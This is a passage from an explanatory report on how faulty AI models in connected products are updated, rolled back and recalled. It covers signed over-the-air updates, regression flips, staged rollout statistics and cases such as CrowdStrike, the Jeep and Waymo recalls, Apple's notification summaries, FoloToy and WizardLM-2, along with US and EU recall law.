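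Business software can develop the same kind of queue, but more slowly. Suppose that a company receives 10,000 invoices a day and its software passes 2 per cent of them, or 200, to clerks who can check 300. If a large supplier changes its invoice format and the share rises to 10 per cent, 1,000 invoices need checking each day and the backlog grows by 700 a day. No one is stranded, and the company has time to bring in temporary staff. The greater danger is that tired clerks start to approve invoices without reading them, while the records still show that a human checked them.

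If the model runs on a supplier's server, an outage sends all 10,000 invoices to the clerks at once, and the supplier's other customers have the same problem at the same time. In an office, the local override is a way to switch off the AI feature and continue by hand. To do this, the company needs its own copy of the documents, a written procedure, and a few employees who have practised it recently.

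## How is a faulty model replaced once it is in the field?

A manual override can stop one device from doing harm, but the fault remains until someone replaces the model. For most connected products, the manufacturer does this with an over-the-air update, a software or model change sent to devices over a network. A faulty update can break a whole fleet within hours.

### The steps of an update

Suppose the maker of the face-recognition lock has learned that its model opens the door to strangers in woolly hats, and has trained a better one. A careful update then goes like this:

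1. **Build.** Engineers compress the new model for each kind of chip in the fleet and give every file a version number.
2. **Test.** They run the regression suite on the finished files, using real locks.
3. **Sign.** A program computes each file's hash, and the people who hold the signing keys sign it.
4. **Deliver.** A small group of locks downloads the file first, and the others follow later.
5. **Verify.** The lock checks the signatures, the hash, the file's length and whether the file suits its hardware.
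6. **Install.** The lock writes the new model into spare storage and leaves the old one where it is.
7. **Switch over.** At a quiet moment it restarts with the new model.
8. **Check.** It runs a few stored test images, confirms that the camera and bolt respond, and reports its new version.
9. **Roll back.** If a check fails, or the lock keeps restarting, it goes back to the old model.

Keeping both versions takes twice the storage, or nearly four gigabytes for a model like the Mercedes-Benz team's. Some of a car's small controllers have no room for a second copy, so Uptane, a standard for securing vehicle updates, recommends that they store a backup elsewhere, such as on the car's main update computer.

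The last step has to work without the network, since a bad update may have cut the connection. It catches only faults that the lock can detect, such as a crash. If the new model lets in strangers without triggering an error, the manufacturer has to order the rollback.

Delivery can take a long time, and a lock whose owner has changed the Wi-Fi password may never get the new model. One use case in Uptane is a carmaker that mails USB sticks to owners to repair a keyless entry system. In a hybrid product, the server may therefore have to work with several generations of the device model for years.

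### Dividing the signing keys

If a single key signs every update, whoever steals it can send each lock a model that opens for anyone. The Update Framework, an open design for update systems, splits the signing among four roles. The framework's *Security* assumes that attackers will sometimes obtain keys.

| Role | What its signature confirms |
|---|---|
| Root | Which keys the other roles may use |
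| Targets | The hash and size of each file |
| Snapshot | Which files the maker released together |
| Timestamp | Whether there is anything new |

The timestamp key has to be online all day, which makes it the easiest to steal. A thief who has only that key can hide new updates from the locks for a while, but can't make them install a fake update. The more powerful keys can stay offline, and a role can require several signatures. If three of five managers must sign, a thief needs three keys. Trust also expires unless someone renews it, and the root role can replace a stolen key.

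Two cars of the same model may contain different parts and need different files, so carmakers need an automated server to select the files for each car, and that server needs its own key. Uptane therefore uses two repositories. The Director repository is the automated server. The Image repository, which people control and change fairly rarely, holds the signed list of genuine files. The car's main update computer installs a file only if the Director selected it and it matches the Image repository's list. An intruder who takes over the Director could select genuine files that don't work together, but can't add a new file.

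The smallest controllers are the weak point because they can check only one signature, the Director's. According to Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0*, such a controller "has no truly secure way to invalidate a signing key". To exploit this, someone who stole the Director's key would also need a way to send messages on the car's internal network, because the main computer still does the full check before passing anything on.

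These protections make it harder for a manufacturer to return to an older model. Attackers often try to reinstall old versions with known security holes, so a device that follows Uptane rejects any file with a lower release number than the one it has. The manufacturer therefore has to sign the old model again under a higher number. Manufacturers should practise this beforehand, because the people who hold the offline keys may be unavailable when a fault appears.

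Like attestation, signatures say nothing about quality, and Uptane explicitly leaves out the case of a trusted package that is itself bad.

### Why a model is harder to check than a code patch

Retraining a model may alter every parameter, and nobody can tell from their values which answers will change. With ordinary code, a programmer can read a corrected line and work out which other parts of the program depend on it.

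When engineers run the old and new models on the same inputs, they usually find some that only the old model handles correctly. Researchers call these negative flips, a term that *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined for image classifiers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted them in several families of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the results on 3,000 multiple-choice questions when Qwen2.5 replaced Qwen2.

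| | Qwen2.5 right | Qwen2.5 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 right | 725 | 274 | 999 |
| Qwen2 wrong | 520 | 1,481 | 2,001 |
| Total | 1,245 | 1,755 | 3,000 |

Accuracy rose by 8.2 percentage points, yet the new model lost 27 per cent of the answers that the old one had right.

This figure is close to a worst case, because the questions were hard for both models and some of Qwen2's correct answers were probably lucky guesses. On school arithmetic, which both models did well, the same update lost only 4.2 per cent of the earlier correct answers. A model that does a narrow job well should have a loss closer to 4.2 per cent, though that would still affect many doors.

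Replacing the base model can introduce new errors even when the fine-tuning procedure stays the same. In *MUSCLE*, a study from Apple, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) used the same procedure to train task-specific adapters (small sets of extra parameters added to a base model) on old and new bases. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, accuracy on a test of everyday language rose only from 72.7 to 72.9 per cent, but 10.3 per cent of all answers went from right to wrong.

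They then trained a second kind of adapter, which copies the old model wherever the new one is making a mistake. This cut the negative flips in that test by 40 per cent and raised accuracy to 79.5 per cent. It helped much less when the new base was far better than the old one, and in one such case flips rose slightly. Using it for repairs also carries a risk, because Echterhoff and colleagues warn that the new model may inherit the old one's biases. A lock trained to imitate its predecessor might keep the same fault with woolly hats.

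Another option is to keep both models and send risky inputs to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with a tenth of the inputs in three tests, and only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. No single warning sign identified the risky inputs for every task and update. Fitting two language models in a phone's memory would also be difficult, although a hybrid product could keep the old one on a server.

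Rolling back also has a drawback, because it usually brings back some errors that the new model had fixed. People who have come to rely on the new version will notice them. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured losses in both directions for models that judge whether search results are relevant. In one set-up, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 per cent of the older model's correct judgements, while going back lost 21.8 per cent of the newer one's.

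### One correction, many variants

A fault in the base model takes more work to fix. In the earlier example of 600 configurations, the manufacturer had three versions of a base model in service. If it replaces one of them with a corrected version, it has to repeat ten fine-tunes, make 40 compressed files and test up to 200 configurations.

Apple let app developers train adapters for the language model built into its operating systems, but each adapter works with only one version of that model. In *Foundation Models adapter training*, Apple told developers to train a separate adapter for each version in use and evaluate every one, including for safety. Because an adapter takes up about 160 MB, Apple advised them to keep the files on a server and let each device download the one it needs. Apple has since ended support for adapters, starting with version 27 of its operating systems, according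 to the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*. An app that depended on an adapter must rely on prompts and outside tools instead, or move the task to another model.

In a hybrid product the model on the server can change too, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) criticizes providers for rarely disclosing what got worse. It proposes a compatibility gate, in which the manufacturer sets limits in advance for each kind of risk and a breach triggers a review before the new version goes into use. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running the regression suite automatically after changes to the model, the prompts or the documents behind the prompts. Both recommendations are sound, but a gate works only if the manufacturer can stay on the old version while it investigates, which for a hosted model depends on the contract.

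### How long should a trial last?

In a staged rollout, the manufacturer sends an update to a small share of devices first and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. A small or short trial can miss a rare defect. Suppose the new lock model wrongly shuts out a resident once in 10,000 device-days, where a device-day is one lock in use for one day. A trial on 1,000 locks for three days covers 3,000 device-days, so it should produce 0.3 failures on average. The chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26 per cent. About three times in four, the manufacturer would see no failures and release the defective model.

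With 10,000 locks, there are three failures on average, and the chance of seeing at least one rises to 95 per cent. If the engineers want to see two failures before they act, the chance is 80 per cent.

The trial group also has to resemble the fleet. Suppose the defect affects only the 2 per cent of locks with a certain camera chip. A random trial of 10,000 locks would include about 200 with that chip, and the chance of seeing a failure in three days would be only 6 per cent. Company employees and keen volunteers also make a poor sample, because they tend to own the newest hardware.

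The considerations so far favor long, large trials, but each day of testing leaves most of the fleet running the faulty old model. In the earlier example, that model lets in two strangers a day across a million locks.

| First stage | Chance of seeing the new defect | Residents shut out, if the update is defective | Strangers let in by locks still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 locks for 3 days | 26% | 0.3 | 6 |
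| 10,000 locks for 3 days | 95% | 3 | 6 |
| 30,000 locks for 1 day | 95% | 3 | 2 |
| All locks at once, first day | Almost 100% | 100 | 0 |

When the fix is urgent, a wider trial is better than a longer one. Testing the fix on 30,000 locks for one day gives as many device-days as testing it on 10,000 for three, and the rest of the fleet waits two days less. But the shorter trial can miss defects that take time to develop, such as a memory leak that crashes the lock on its third day.

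Whether to hold a trial depends on how the two harms compare. Suppose the manufacturer considers a stranger in the house ten times as bad as a resident shut out, and would need a day to withdraw a bad update from the whole fleet. The one-day trial is then worthwhile if the chance that the update is defective exceeds about one in five. For the three-day trial on 10,000 locks, the threshold is nearly two in three. A team that has tested its fix well might reasonably skip the longer trial, even though it would insist on one for a routine improvement.

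The manufacturer can often avoid this dilemma by switching off the faulty function while it tests the replacement. For instance, it can set every lock to require a code as well as a face. Residents will complain, but the manufacturer can then run the trial for as long as necessary. Changing the setting is also an update, so it should try the change on a few locks first.

### When the update is the fault

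The best-known failure of an update channel happened on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a file that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the update crippled millions of devices, and Microsoft estimated the number at 8.5 million. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment.

The file contained rules for spotting attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program on the computer supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months, because every earlier set of rules, like the rules in the automated tests, accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never read it. The new file was the first to require a particular value there. The program tried to read the missing value, and because it ran inside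 the kernel, the core of Windows, it crashed the whole computer.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that crashed on startup couldn't download a correction. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. It took until July 29 for about 99 per cent of the Windows machines to be back online.

Falcon also contains AI models, but they played no part in the crash. CrowdStrike built those models into its full software releases, which went through long testing. It released the rules faster, without a staged rollout, and describes them as configuration data, not code. Model files are also data, and a manufacturer that releases them through a quicker, less careful process than its code risks the same kind of accident.

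The company has since added a check on the number of fields and a safeguard against reading past the end of the list. It now releases new rules in stages, gathering telemetry between stages, and lets customers decide when and where to install them. It also hired two outside firms to review its code. Microsoft requires makers of security software in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). It also announced a preview of a way to run such software outside the kernel, where a crash is less likely to stop the whole computer. A security specialist quoted by CIO Dive thinks the failure would have been much less severe under that arrangement.

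In a smaller case, some owners of the Jeep Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, installed an update on October 10, 2025, to the car's Uconnect system, which runs its screen and connected services. Some then reported suddenly losing power while driving, according to *24,000-Plus Jeep Wrangler 4xe PHEVs Recalled for Software Update Issue*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) gives the manufacturer's explanation. The update changed software in the telematics box, which handles the car's wireless connection. Incomplete messages from the box could then restart the computer that controls the hybrid drive, with no warning to the driver.

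The recall covers 24,238 vehicles. By October 14, four days after the update, the US regulator had received more than 200 complaints. It telephoned the manufacturer, FCA US, which opened an investigation the same day. FCA US knew of no crashes or injuries. It stopped the loss of power with a "backend policy" update on its own servers while it worked on a permanent repair.

If each complaint came from a different vehicle, owners of about 0.8 per cent of the affected Jeeps complained within four days. At that rate, a trial on 1,000 vehicles would have produced about eight complaints, so even a modest trial could have revealed the defect, as long as someone was reading them. The case also shows why testing only the changed part isn't enough. A carmaker that updates a voice assistant needs to check the brakes and the engine too, unless the car's design keeps them fully separate from the assistant.

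Both updates came from the legitimate maker through its normal channel. Better protection of the signing keys would have prevented neither.

### Changing a product that a regulator has approved

For some products, the manufacturer also needs permission to replace a model. In the United States, a company normally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it significantly changes an approved medical device. This is awkward for AI because a model that reads scans may need retraining whenever hospitals buy a new type of scanner.

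Congress created a way round this in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, make the changes in it without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance for AI, finalised in December 2024, a plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For the scan reader, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the model still finds at least 95 per cent of the tumours in a fixed test set.

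A plan of this kind handles foreseeable improvements well but helps less with an unexpected fault, because the plan probably won't include the repair. Older FDA guidance, from 2017, often lets a company restore a device to its approved specification without a new application. That is easy to apply to a bug in ordinary code, but it is harder to show that retraining a model restores the old behaviour and changes nothing else, because many answers can flip. A good plan would therefore set limits on negative flips as well as on average accuracy.

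Cars have a different system in the countries that apply UN Regulation 156. It took effect in January 2021, and the European Union has required it for new types of vehicle since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. The authorities approve the manufacturer's process for managing updates, and the manufacturer must then:

- record which software versions each approved type of vehicle contains;
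- work out before each update whether it affects anything covered by the approval, or any other system needed for safe driving;
- protect updates against tampering, and tell the owner what they change;
- make sure that a vehicle returns to its previous software or a safe state if an over-the-air update fails.

If an update changes what the authorities approved, the manufacturer has to ask for a new or extended approval. The second duty on the list is meant to catch the kind of interaction that stopped the Jeeps, but an approved process can't guarantee that the engineers spot it. The United States doesn't apply the regulation. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles, and the regulator steps in afterwards if it finds a defect.

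Neither system was designed for a model that runs on someone else's server. If a car's assistant sends hard questions to a hosted model, the provider may change that model several times a year. A manufacturer can keep these changes out of the approval process by ensuring that the hosted model cannot affect safety functions, which is good design even without that benefit.

### When the maker stops

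A refrigerator can last ten or fifteen years, and few technology companies promise to support anything for that long. When support ends, a model on the device can keep running with its faults uncorrected, but a product that depends on a server may stop working. Humane, an American start-up, sold a wearable AI assistant called the AI Pin and switched off its servers on February 28, 2025, ten days after announcing that HP would buy most of its assets. The pins could no longer answer questions or make calls.

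Embodied, the maker of a children's talking robot called Moxie, ran out of money at the end of 2024. It prepared software that lets owners run a replacement server at home, so that at least some of the robots could keep working. This is a decent solution for a hobbyist, but most parents will not run a server.

Signing keys make it difficult for a manufacturer to close in an orderly way. If the keys are lost with the company, nobody can send a repaired model to the devices, even if volunteers have made one. If another firm buys the keys, it gains control of every lock in the fleet. Under The Update Framework, devices stop accepting signatures that nobody has renewed, which protects them from someone who finds an old key years later. A manufacturer could agree in advance to leave its keys with a trustee, or design the lock so that an owner standing next to it can authorise other software.

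The EU's Cyber Resilience Act turns some of this into law. It covers most products that connect to a network, including their software and the maker's own servers where the product needs them to work. It entered into force on December 10, 2024, and its duties arrive in stages:

| Date in the Act | What begins |
|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours |
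| December 11, 2027 | The main duties apply to products placed on the market from then on, including security by design and support |

The support period must reflect how long people can expect to use the product, and must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. Security updates must nearly always be free, and each one must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later. Where possible, the manufacturer must offer them separately from new features, so that an owner who doesn't want a new assistant can still get the security fix. A company that is closing down and can't meet its duties must warn the authorities and, as far as it can, its customers.

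The Act will help with locks and refrigerators. It doesn't cover approved cars and medical devices, because they have their own rules. It also exempts most products sold before December 2027 from everything except the reporting duty, unless the maker substantially changes them later.

A bigger gap for AI is that the Act covers only weaknesses an attacker can exploit. A lock that opens to anyone in a woolly hat is probably covered, because a burglar could wear one. A refrigerator that mistakes spoiled chicken for fresh probably isn't, so its maker could meet every duty in the Act without correcting the model. Other laws may still require a repair when a product is dangerous.

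## When is an embedded model recalled, and does recall work?

A manufacturer can change a model whenever it likes, and regulators take no interest in most updates. A recall is a formal duty or decision to repair, restrict or withdraw a product already in use. It usually leaves a public record of the fault, and in the United States a carmaker can't charge owners for the repair.

A recalled product can stay in use while it is fixed, though many people think it has to go back to the factory. When Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis, the cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets while the company worked on their software. ABC7 Los Angeles reported in June 2026 that Waymo was pulling the cars off the road, but an editor's note in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) now corrects this.

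### Forms of recall, and who can order them

The table includes two measures, removal of a function and cut-off by a supplier, that companies often take without calling them recalls.

| Form | Example | Who can decide on it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair by update | A robotaxi gets new driving software | The manufacturer, or a safety regulator |
| Restriction of the operating domain | A robotaxi may no longer use freeways | The operator, or the authority that issued its permit |
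| Removal of a function | A phone stops summarising the news | The manufacturer, or a safety regulator |
| Cut-off by a supplier | A toy loses access to the model on a server | The company that provides the model |
| Physical return | An owner sends back a door lock for a refund | The manufacturer, or a safety regulator |

A US carmaker that discovers a safety defect has five working days to report it to NHTSA. NHTSA can also order a recall, but first it must investigate, find an unreasonable risk to safety and give the company a chance to reply. Most companies file before NHTSA orders a recall, which is why they call their recalls voluntary.

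An authority that issues permits can act faster. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) may revoke a robotaxi company's permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk" of injury or an "imminent hazard". Inside Global Tech points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", so the department has a lot of discretion. The DMV says that under its 2026 rules it can also restrict or suspend a permit if cars stay in an emergency zone after an order to leave.

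A model supplier needs the least evidence because it acts under its own terms of service and doesn't have to prove a defect to anyone. A critical press report may be enough.

Limiting the conditions in which a model operates is often the first step, since it doesn't require a better model. In May 2026, Waymo recalled cars because they might drive into floodwater. It had already tightened the weather limits on its service and changed the cars' maps, and every affected car had these changes by April 20, but it had no permanent repair. NHTSA recorded the changes as an interim remedy and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the permanent one.

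### Waymo's June recall

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways with nobody at the wheel. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, either because the software didn't recognise the zone or because it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

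| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes |
| May 19 | Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes |
| June 8 | Its Safety Board decided on a recall |
| June 16 | It began to update the cars |
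| June 25 | It began to resume freeway driving |
| June 29 | All vehicles capable of driverless operation had the new software |

The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed the operations that support its software, to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered one.

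The restriction came four weeks before the first update and almost three weeks before the decision to recall. It gave construction workers most of their early protection, and Waymo could impose it without understanding the fault. An operator that owns its fleet can do this overnight, but a carmaker that has sold its cars would find it much harder to tell thousands of owners to stay off freeways.

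### The two recalls of November

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. Each covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

One recall concerned junctions where a police officer directs traffic. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions and then had a collision after something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo completed the update on November 6, almost two weeks before the filing, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). No car was still waiting for a repair when the recall became public.

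The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and it had no remedy. The filing lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, the day Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On November 9, three more cars entered lanes that construction crews had closed with cones, bringing the total to eleven. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the incidents.

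A day later, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on a freeway in San Francisco, and briefly drove on the shoulder. On November 11 the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the cars kept entering construction zones despite corrective actions, as Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The ban applies to both of Waymo's permits, one for its commercial service and one for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

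California's order didn't apply in Phoenix or Miami, but Waymo itself withdrew its cars from freeways in its other markets about a week after the ban began. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had by then halted Waymo's freeway rides in California twice in 2026.

The state acted two days after the last closed-lane incident and eight days before Waymo filed the federal recall. The main advantage of requiring a permit is that regulators can act this quickly. Makers of door locks and refrigerators don't need a permit to operate, so no authority can stop their products as quickly.

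### Did the June repair work?

The June filing describes 13 cars entering closed areas over 38 days, and the November filing describes 11 over 40 days. The similar counts are only weak evidence that the repair achieved little, because neither comes with the number of freeway miles driven, and the recalled fleet had grown by 16 per cent. The filings also describe the fault slightly differently, since a lane can be closed for reasons other than construction.

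The November count starts on October 1, more than three months after Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25. If no car entered a closed lane in between, the repair probably worked at first, and a later software release or an unfamiliar kind of closure brought the problem back. If the filing omits earlier incidents, the repair may have been incomplete from the beginning. Either way, it did not fix the fault permanently. The evidence against the November 6 update is clearer, because three cars entered closed lanes three days later.

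A company can't quickly confirm such a repair on the road. The 13 incidents before the June recall happened on only three days, perhaps because cars with the same software made the same mistake at the same closure. If a closure confused the cars about three times in 38 days of normal driving, and the repair changed nothing, the chance of 38 days without an incident would be e^(−3), or 5 per cent. The company would need more than five weeks of normal freeway driving without an incident before it had good evidence that the repair worked. Simulations and test tracks can provide some of that evidence sooner, but only for closures the engineers have thought of.

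An earlier Waymo recall raises the same doubt. In some circumstances, cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while its lights were still flashing. All the affected cars had new software by the time Waymo submitted NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* in December 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars to find out whether the update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal. Publicity can't explain why a repaired car passes a stopped bus, though it may have made schools more likely to report violations.

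Nobody can confirm by inspection that a model has been fixed, so a recall report should include statistics. NHTSA could reasonably ask a company how many closures it tested, how many miles its cars drove afterwards, and how many incidents it recorded in the following six months.

### How many products get the repair?

Most recalled cars belong to private owners, who have to take them to a workshop. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) reports an average completion rate of 65.8 per cent for US vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. These recalls had been running for at least five quarters, so roughly a third of the vehicles were still unrepaired after more than a year.

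| Recall | Share of vehicles repaired |
|---|---|
| US vehicle recalls begun in 2012–2022, average | 65.8% |
| US vehicles up to three years old | About 87% |
| Takata air bags in Australia | 99.9% |
| Waymo's June 2026 recall, by update | 100%, within 13 days |

Age is the main reason for the difference between the first two rows. New cars go back to the dealer for servicing, while older ones change hands, so recall letters go to the wrong address. One manufacturer found that about 45 per cent of owners with an outstanding recall might not be receiving its notices. In surveys, about 40 per cent of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting the repair.

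NHTSA has no power to make owners cooperate with a recall. Australia reached its very high repair rate by refusing to register cars with unrepaired Takata air bags, which could explode and throw metal fragments at the people inside. Germany also withdraws the registration of cars whose owners ignore a recall.

NHTSA gives no average completion rate for remote repairs, and Waymo's 100 per cent isn't a fair estimate for other companies. Waymo owns all the cars, so it had no other owners to persuade or, according to the filing, to notify. A privately owned car may be parked out of range or have an expired data connection, and its owner may keep postponing the installation. Remote repair removes the trip to the workshop, but the oldest cars, which have the lowest completion rates, are also the least likely to support it.

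Completion rates count installations and don't measure whether a repair works. If a workshop repair removes 95 per cent of the risk in each car it reaches, and it reaches 65.8 per cent of cars, it removes about 63 per cent of the risk across the fleet. A remote update that reaches 99 per cent of cars but removes only half the risk in each would remove just under 50 per cent. Getting owners to the workshop is usually the harder problem with a mechanical part, but with a model it may be harder to find a repair that works.

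### The US proposals on remote recalls

At RecallsNext, a November 2026 NHTSA meeting on the future of recalls, the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that remote repairs usually reach high completion rates, according to 网通社's *美国NHTSA推进车辆召回机制改革，将OTA升级作为提升修复率核心路径* (2026), a Chinese news report. NHTSA regulates remote recalls the same way as workshop recalls but is looking for more flexible ways to notify owners. The meeting also discussed how remote recalls should apply to automated vehicles.

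A manufacturer must mail a letter to each owner within 60 days of telling NHTSA about a recall, even if the car no longer needs a repair. 网通社 reports that in 2024 Tesla corrected the tyre-pressure warning on about 700,000 cars by software update before the official notices went out. Owners who receive letters that require no action may learn to ignore the next one, which could be about an air bag. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed that manufacturers send electronic notices in addition to letters.

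More flexible notices for completed repairs make sense, as long as owners still get one. Someone who knows what the fault was can recognise it if it returns, which is a real possibility after the school-bus recall. A dashboard message would work better than a letter, because the current driver sees it even if the car has changed hands.

NHTSA is also offering states $1.5 million to include recall information in their registration reminders. Letters from state motor vehicle departments have sometimes led to two to three times as many repairs as manufacturers' letters alone. These measures should get more repairs done, but none of them includes a check on whether an update has fixed the fault.

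### Apple, FoloToy and medical devices

Apple suspended part of an iPhone feature without recalling any phones. In December 2024 the BBC complained that the feature, which uses AI to summarise notifications, had produced a false headline under the BBC's name saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly. In mid-January 2025, after more false headlines, it suspended them for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its operating system. The general release followed later that month.

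Apple stopped using the model to summarise news notifications, where mistakes did the most damage, but kept it for other notifications, so it didn't need a better model. No regulator ordered the change, and Apple made it about five weeks after the BBC complained. Because the model ran on the phone, the change depended on owners installing an update. Apple brought news summaries back later in 2025 as an option, with a warning that they could be wrong.

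A supplier can cut off access to its model much faster. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy. The bear, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, had told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and had discussed sexual subjects in detail. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access within days. FoloToy also stopped selling the toy, announced a safety review, and put the bear back on sale before the end of the month.

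OpenAI could cut off the toy's model without any parent's help because the model was on a server. But a cut-off alone doesn't get parents a refund or let them know what the toy may already have said to their child. It also covers only one supplier's model, so the manufacturer can connect the toy to another. A teddy bear can lose its model with little harm, but a door lock that relies on a server needs a fallback state for cut-offs as well as outages.

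Medical devices have the best recall statistics. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6.3 per cent, had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation tended to have more recalls.

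An FDA recall can mean correcting a device in the hospital or removing it. Manufacturers decide on most recalls, but the agency can order one if there is a reasonable probability of death or serious harm. The study counts any recall of a device that contains AI, so some of the 182 recalls may have had nothing to do with a model. The average of three recalls per device doesn't prove that repairs failed, because one device can have several unrelated faults. The early timing of the recalls suggests that many faults were present when the devices went on sale and that better testing might have found them.

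### What European authorities can order

European law defines "recall" more narrowly than NHTSA does. Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, a recall is a measure to get a product back from consumers, while a withdrawal stops products in the supply chain from reaching them. An update that makes a product safe would normally be a corrective measure rather than a recall. The AI Act's definition is a little broader and covers returning an AI system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. OpenAI's cut-off would come close to disabling use in this sense if an authority had ordered it.

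| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| December 13, 2024 | The General Product Safety Regulation |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2027 | The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| August 2, 2028 | The AI Act's duties for AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products, such as lifts |

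The last two dates are later than the original ones because the EU postponed these duties. Once they apply, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. National authorities can order the same steps if a system presents a risk and doesn't comply, and the company then has at most 15 working days to act.

For most household products, the General Product Safety Regulation matters more, and it is already in force. It fills gaps left by more specific safety laws and requires manufacturers to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". It could therefore apply to a refrigerator that mistakes spoiled chicken for fresh, a fault that the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover. A manufacturer that believes its product is dangerous must act without waiting for an order, and an authority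 can order a recall if the manufacturer fails to act.

In a European recall, the manufacturer must normally let the consumer choose between at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement and refund. It must directly contact every customer it can identify, and its notice may not use words that make the risk seem smaller, such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". According to Wilkins, Waymo described its November filings as "voluntary recalls" and "standard steps". A European notice to consumers could not use the first phrase.

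### Copies that nobody can recall

In April 2024, a team at Microsoft published the open-weight WizardLM-2 models and took them down about a day later because it had forgotten to test them for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the models and soon put copies back online.

Microsoft had no way to retrieve those files. A publisher doesn't have a list of everyone who holds a copy, since one person can pass the files to another. The model needs no server and doesn't check whether it still has permission to run. The AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but such an order has no effect on a copy on someone's laptop.

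Companies and authorities can still do several things that partly replace a recall:

- The publisher can remove the files, explain the fault and release a corrected version. This helps users who want a safe model and does nothing about those who prefer the faulty one.
- Websites and cloud services that host models can delete copies. They can match exact copies by hash, but would have to find compressed or fine-tuned ones by name, by stated lineage or by testing them.
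- Manufacturers can find out which of their products descend from the model and recall those. This is the most useful substitute for embedded models, because their manufacturers usually still have an update channel.
- Regulators can stop companies from selling products that contain the model.

All of these work better on companies than on private individuals, and none works on someone who wants to misuse the model. The publisher has more control before the release. If it offers a new model only on its own servers for the first few months, it can still switch the model off while users are discovering the worst faults.

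## Do products built on the same base model fail together?

A recall covers one manufacturer's products. If the fault came from the base model, products from other manufacturers may have it too, and their owners will hear nothing about the recall.

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than independent failures would. One possible cause is monoculture, which *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended the term to similar systems that share components, such as training data or a base model.

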